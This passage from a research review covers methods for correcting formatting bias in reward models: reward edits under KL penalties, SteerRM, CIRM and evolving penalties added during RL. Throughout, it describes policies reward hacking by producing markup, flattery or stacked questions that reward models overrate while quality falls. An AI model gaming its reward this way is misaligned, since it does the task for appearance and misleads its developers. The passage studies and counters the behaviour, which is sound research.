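Replacing the whole reward model worked better. Estimated quality rose by about 0.07 to 0.27 standard deviations with the three replacements, but markup and length also increased. A better reward model may therefore improve the content without reducing the formatting.

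### Lowering both markup prices

In a later test, Wang and colleagues compared equal and opposite changes to the reward for headers and lists, leaving the reward for summaries unchanged. They trained from three policies for 400 steps at three strengths of the KL penalty. The next table shows the effect of reducing the reward for headers and lists, relative to the control. The markup figures are approximate, calculated by multiplying the published forecast by the published ratio of actual to forecast change.

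| KL coefficient | Pieces of markup per response | Length in tokens | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | −43 | +261 | −0.48 |
| 0.005 | −6.3 | +150 | −0.07 |
| 0.02 | −6.5 | −3 | −0.01 |

At the weakest KL penalty, the policy removed a great deal of markup, but every response ran to the length limit and quality fell sharply. At the strongest penalty (the bottom row), it removed about as much markup as at the middle setting, with almost no change in length or quality. This is the most encouraging result for a developer who wants less markup, although it comes from one small model. Under the researchers' rule, the results at the other two settings are only descriptive, because too many responses reached the length limit.

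Wang and colleagues predicted that cutting the reward for markdown would move the policy further from its starting point than raising it, and it did at all three settings. They also predicted that quality would fall more after the cut, in line with the greater distance, but this was wrong. Their prediction of how quickly the policy would respond to the cut compared with the rise was also wrong.

### Exploratory findings

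After seeing these results, the researchers measured the covariance again on the policies at step 400. With the strongest KL penalty, the incentive to remove markup had doubled. At the middle setting it had reversed, so the reward model edited to discourage markup now favoured markup relative to the control. They don't know why.

In another exploratory analysis of the main experiment, the gap between the original reward model's score and estimated quality grew most under the edits that moved the policy furthest. Lowering the reward for headers moved it furthest. The later test did not confirm the link between distance and quality, so that link remains a hypothesis. A modest precaution is to recompute the forecast at a checkpoint, especially after lowering the reward for something the policy produces often.

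### SteerRM: switching off format features

Sun and colleagues leave the reward model's weights unchanged and alter its internal activations as it scores a response. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates another model's activations into a large set of features and then reconstructs the activations from them. Only a few features are active at once, and people can often recognize what a feature responds to. One in this study responds to the double asterisks around bold text.

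SteerRM works in three steps:

1. A language model writes 500 answers in markdown and makes a plain copy of each by removing only the markup.
2. Software compares the features' activations on the two versions and selects the ten that rise most strongly and consistently with markdown.
3. When the reward model scores a new response, the software sets these ten features to zero and passes the reconstructed activations to the next layer.

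The average accuracy of the six reward models rose from 46.2% to 53.5% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the richer style. It fell from 88.1% to 83.0% on Easy comparisons, but by only one percentage point on Normal ones, which best test whether the reward models could still judge content.

Separating the features mattered, since overall accuracy fell from about 70% to between 48% and 60% when Sun and colleagues instead subtracted the average difference between activations for markdown and plain text. Even the selected features can carry information about content. Applying the ten features found in one reward model to the Tulu 3 reward model raised its Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%.

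Sun and colleagues tested only reward models and did not train a policy, so the effect on responses is unknown. SteerRM would probably detect bold lead-ins, which a rule that counts bullets would miss, because they would activate the feature for double asterisks. SteerRM might still miss a layout that uses no markdown, such as short lines beginning with "First" and "Second".

### CIRM: replacing activations with their medians

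CIRM, Shinoda and colleagues' method, also changes activations during scoring, but it acts on individual neurons. On 500 examples, they measured how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with length, paragraph breaks, bold markers, exclamation marks or word overlap with the question. They then fixed the most strongly correlated neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median values, so their activations no longer varied between responses. The five features did not include list markers.

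CIRM changed accuracy on Hard comparisons very little. It rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX.

Shinoda and colleagues used the corrected scores to pick the best and worst of five existing responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained policies on those pairs with DPO. In RL, a policy generates new responses during training and could learn to produce ones that the corrected reward model overrates, but these policies were trained only on existing responses.

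| Gemma-2-9B | Bold markers per response |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 14.8 |
| GRM | 21.2 |
| GRM with CIRM | 20.1 |
| FsfairX | 18.6 |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 18.4 |

(The count treats each pair of asterisks as one marker, so a bold passage normally has two.)

CIRM removed only a small part of the increase because it barely changed which responses were preferred. The share of pairs in which the preferred response had more bold text fell from 65.3% to 65.0% with GRM and rose from 67.1% to 68.3% with FsfairX.

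The tuning data may explain this. The researchers used examples from RewardBench, a general test of reward models, to choose how many neurons to fix. In the rest of that benchmark, every published accuracy on pairs where the better response had less bold text is either 66.67% or 100%, which suggests there were as few as three such pairs. If they were equally rare in the tuning data, suppressing the reward for bold text would have done little to improve results there.

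Quality improved somewhat. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is itself biased toward bold text, but bold text changed so little in the Gemma runs that this bias probably isn't the main reason for the improvement. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, rose by up to one point in three of four settings and fell slightly in the fourth.

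### Penalties that change during training

All these corrections are in place before the policy starts to exploit them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, add corrections during RL. Their reward is

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties the response triggers

Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores, and looks for flaws that the reward model seems to reward. It can write one new penalty each time, if the flaw appears in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every response against the active penalties. The system removes a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

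The researchers trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on clinical counselling and story writing. The table compares the final phase of training with the best checkpoint from the run without penalties.

| Benchmark | Reward model only, best | Reward model only, end | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Story writing (0 to 100) | 58.9 | 56.0 | 60.8 |

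Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. On both tasks, the policy trained with penalties finished above the best checkpoint trained without them. Language models judged both benchmarks, and the main judge was the same model that wrote the penalties. Two other judges also ranked the counselling run with penalties higher, but that comparison includes only one run with penalties and one without.

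Markup was a minor part of this experiment. One of the 13 penalties in a run with longer conversations targeted numbered or bulleted protocols, which made a counsellor's reply feel like homework. Other penalties covered stacked questions, unwanted explanations and excessive praise. The results show that changing penalties can preserve quality, but they don't measure how the penalties affect headers, bold text or lists.

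Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. They built about 15,000 preference pairs against the behaviours that the penalties had caught in counselling, and used them to retrain the reward model. A new policy trained without penalties again improved at first and then declined. When they trained with penalties on the new reward model, the language model found mostly different flaws, although stacked questions appeared again. This is better evidence for substitution than the markup experiment, but it concerns conversational habits rather than formatting.

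If a policy moved from bullets to bold lead-ins, this method could add a penalty for the new layout, whereas a fixed per-bullet penalty would miss it. The method could do this only after the layout had appeared in several responses, and the penalty would need careful wording. Penalizing a response because it "uses a numbered list" might be reasonable for a counsellor's reply, but the same rule would also penalize a good recipe.
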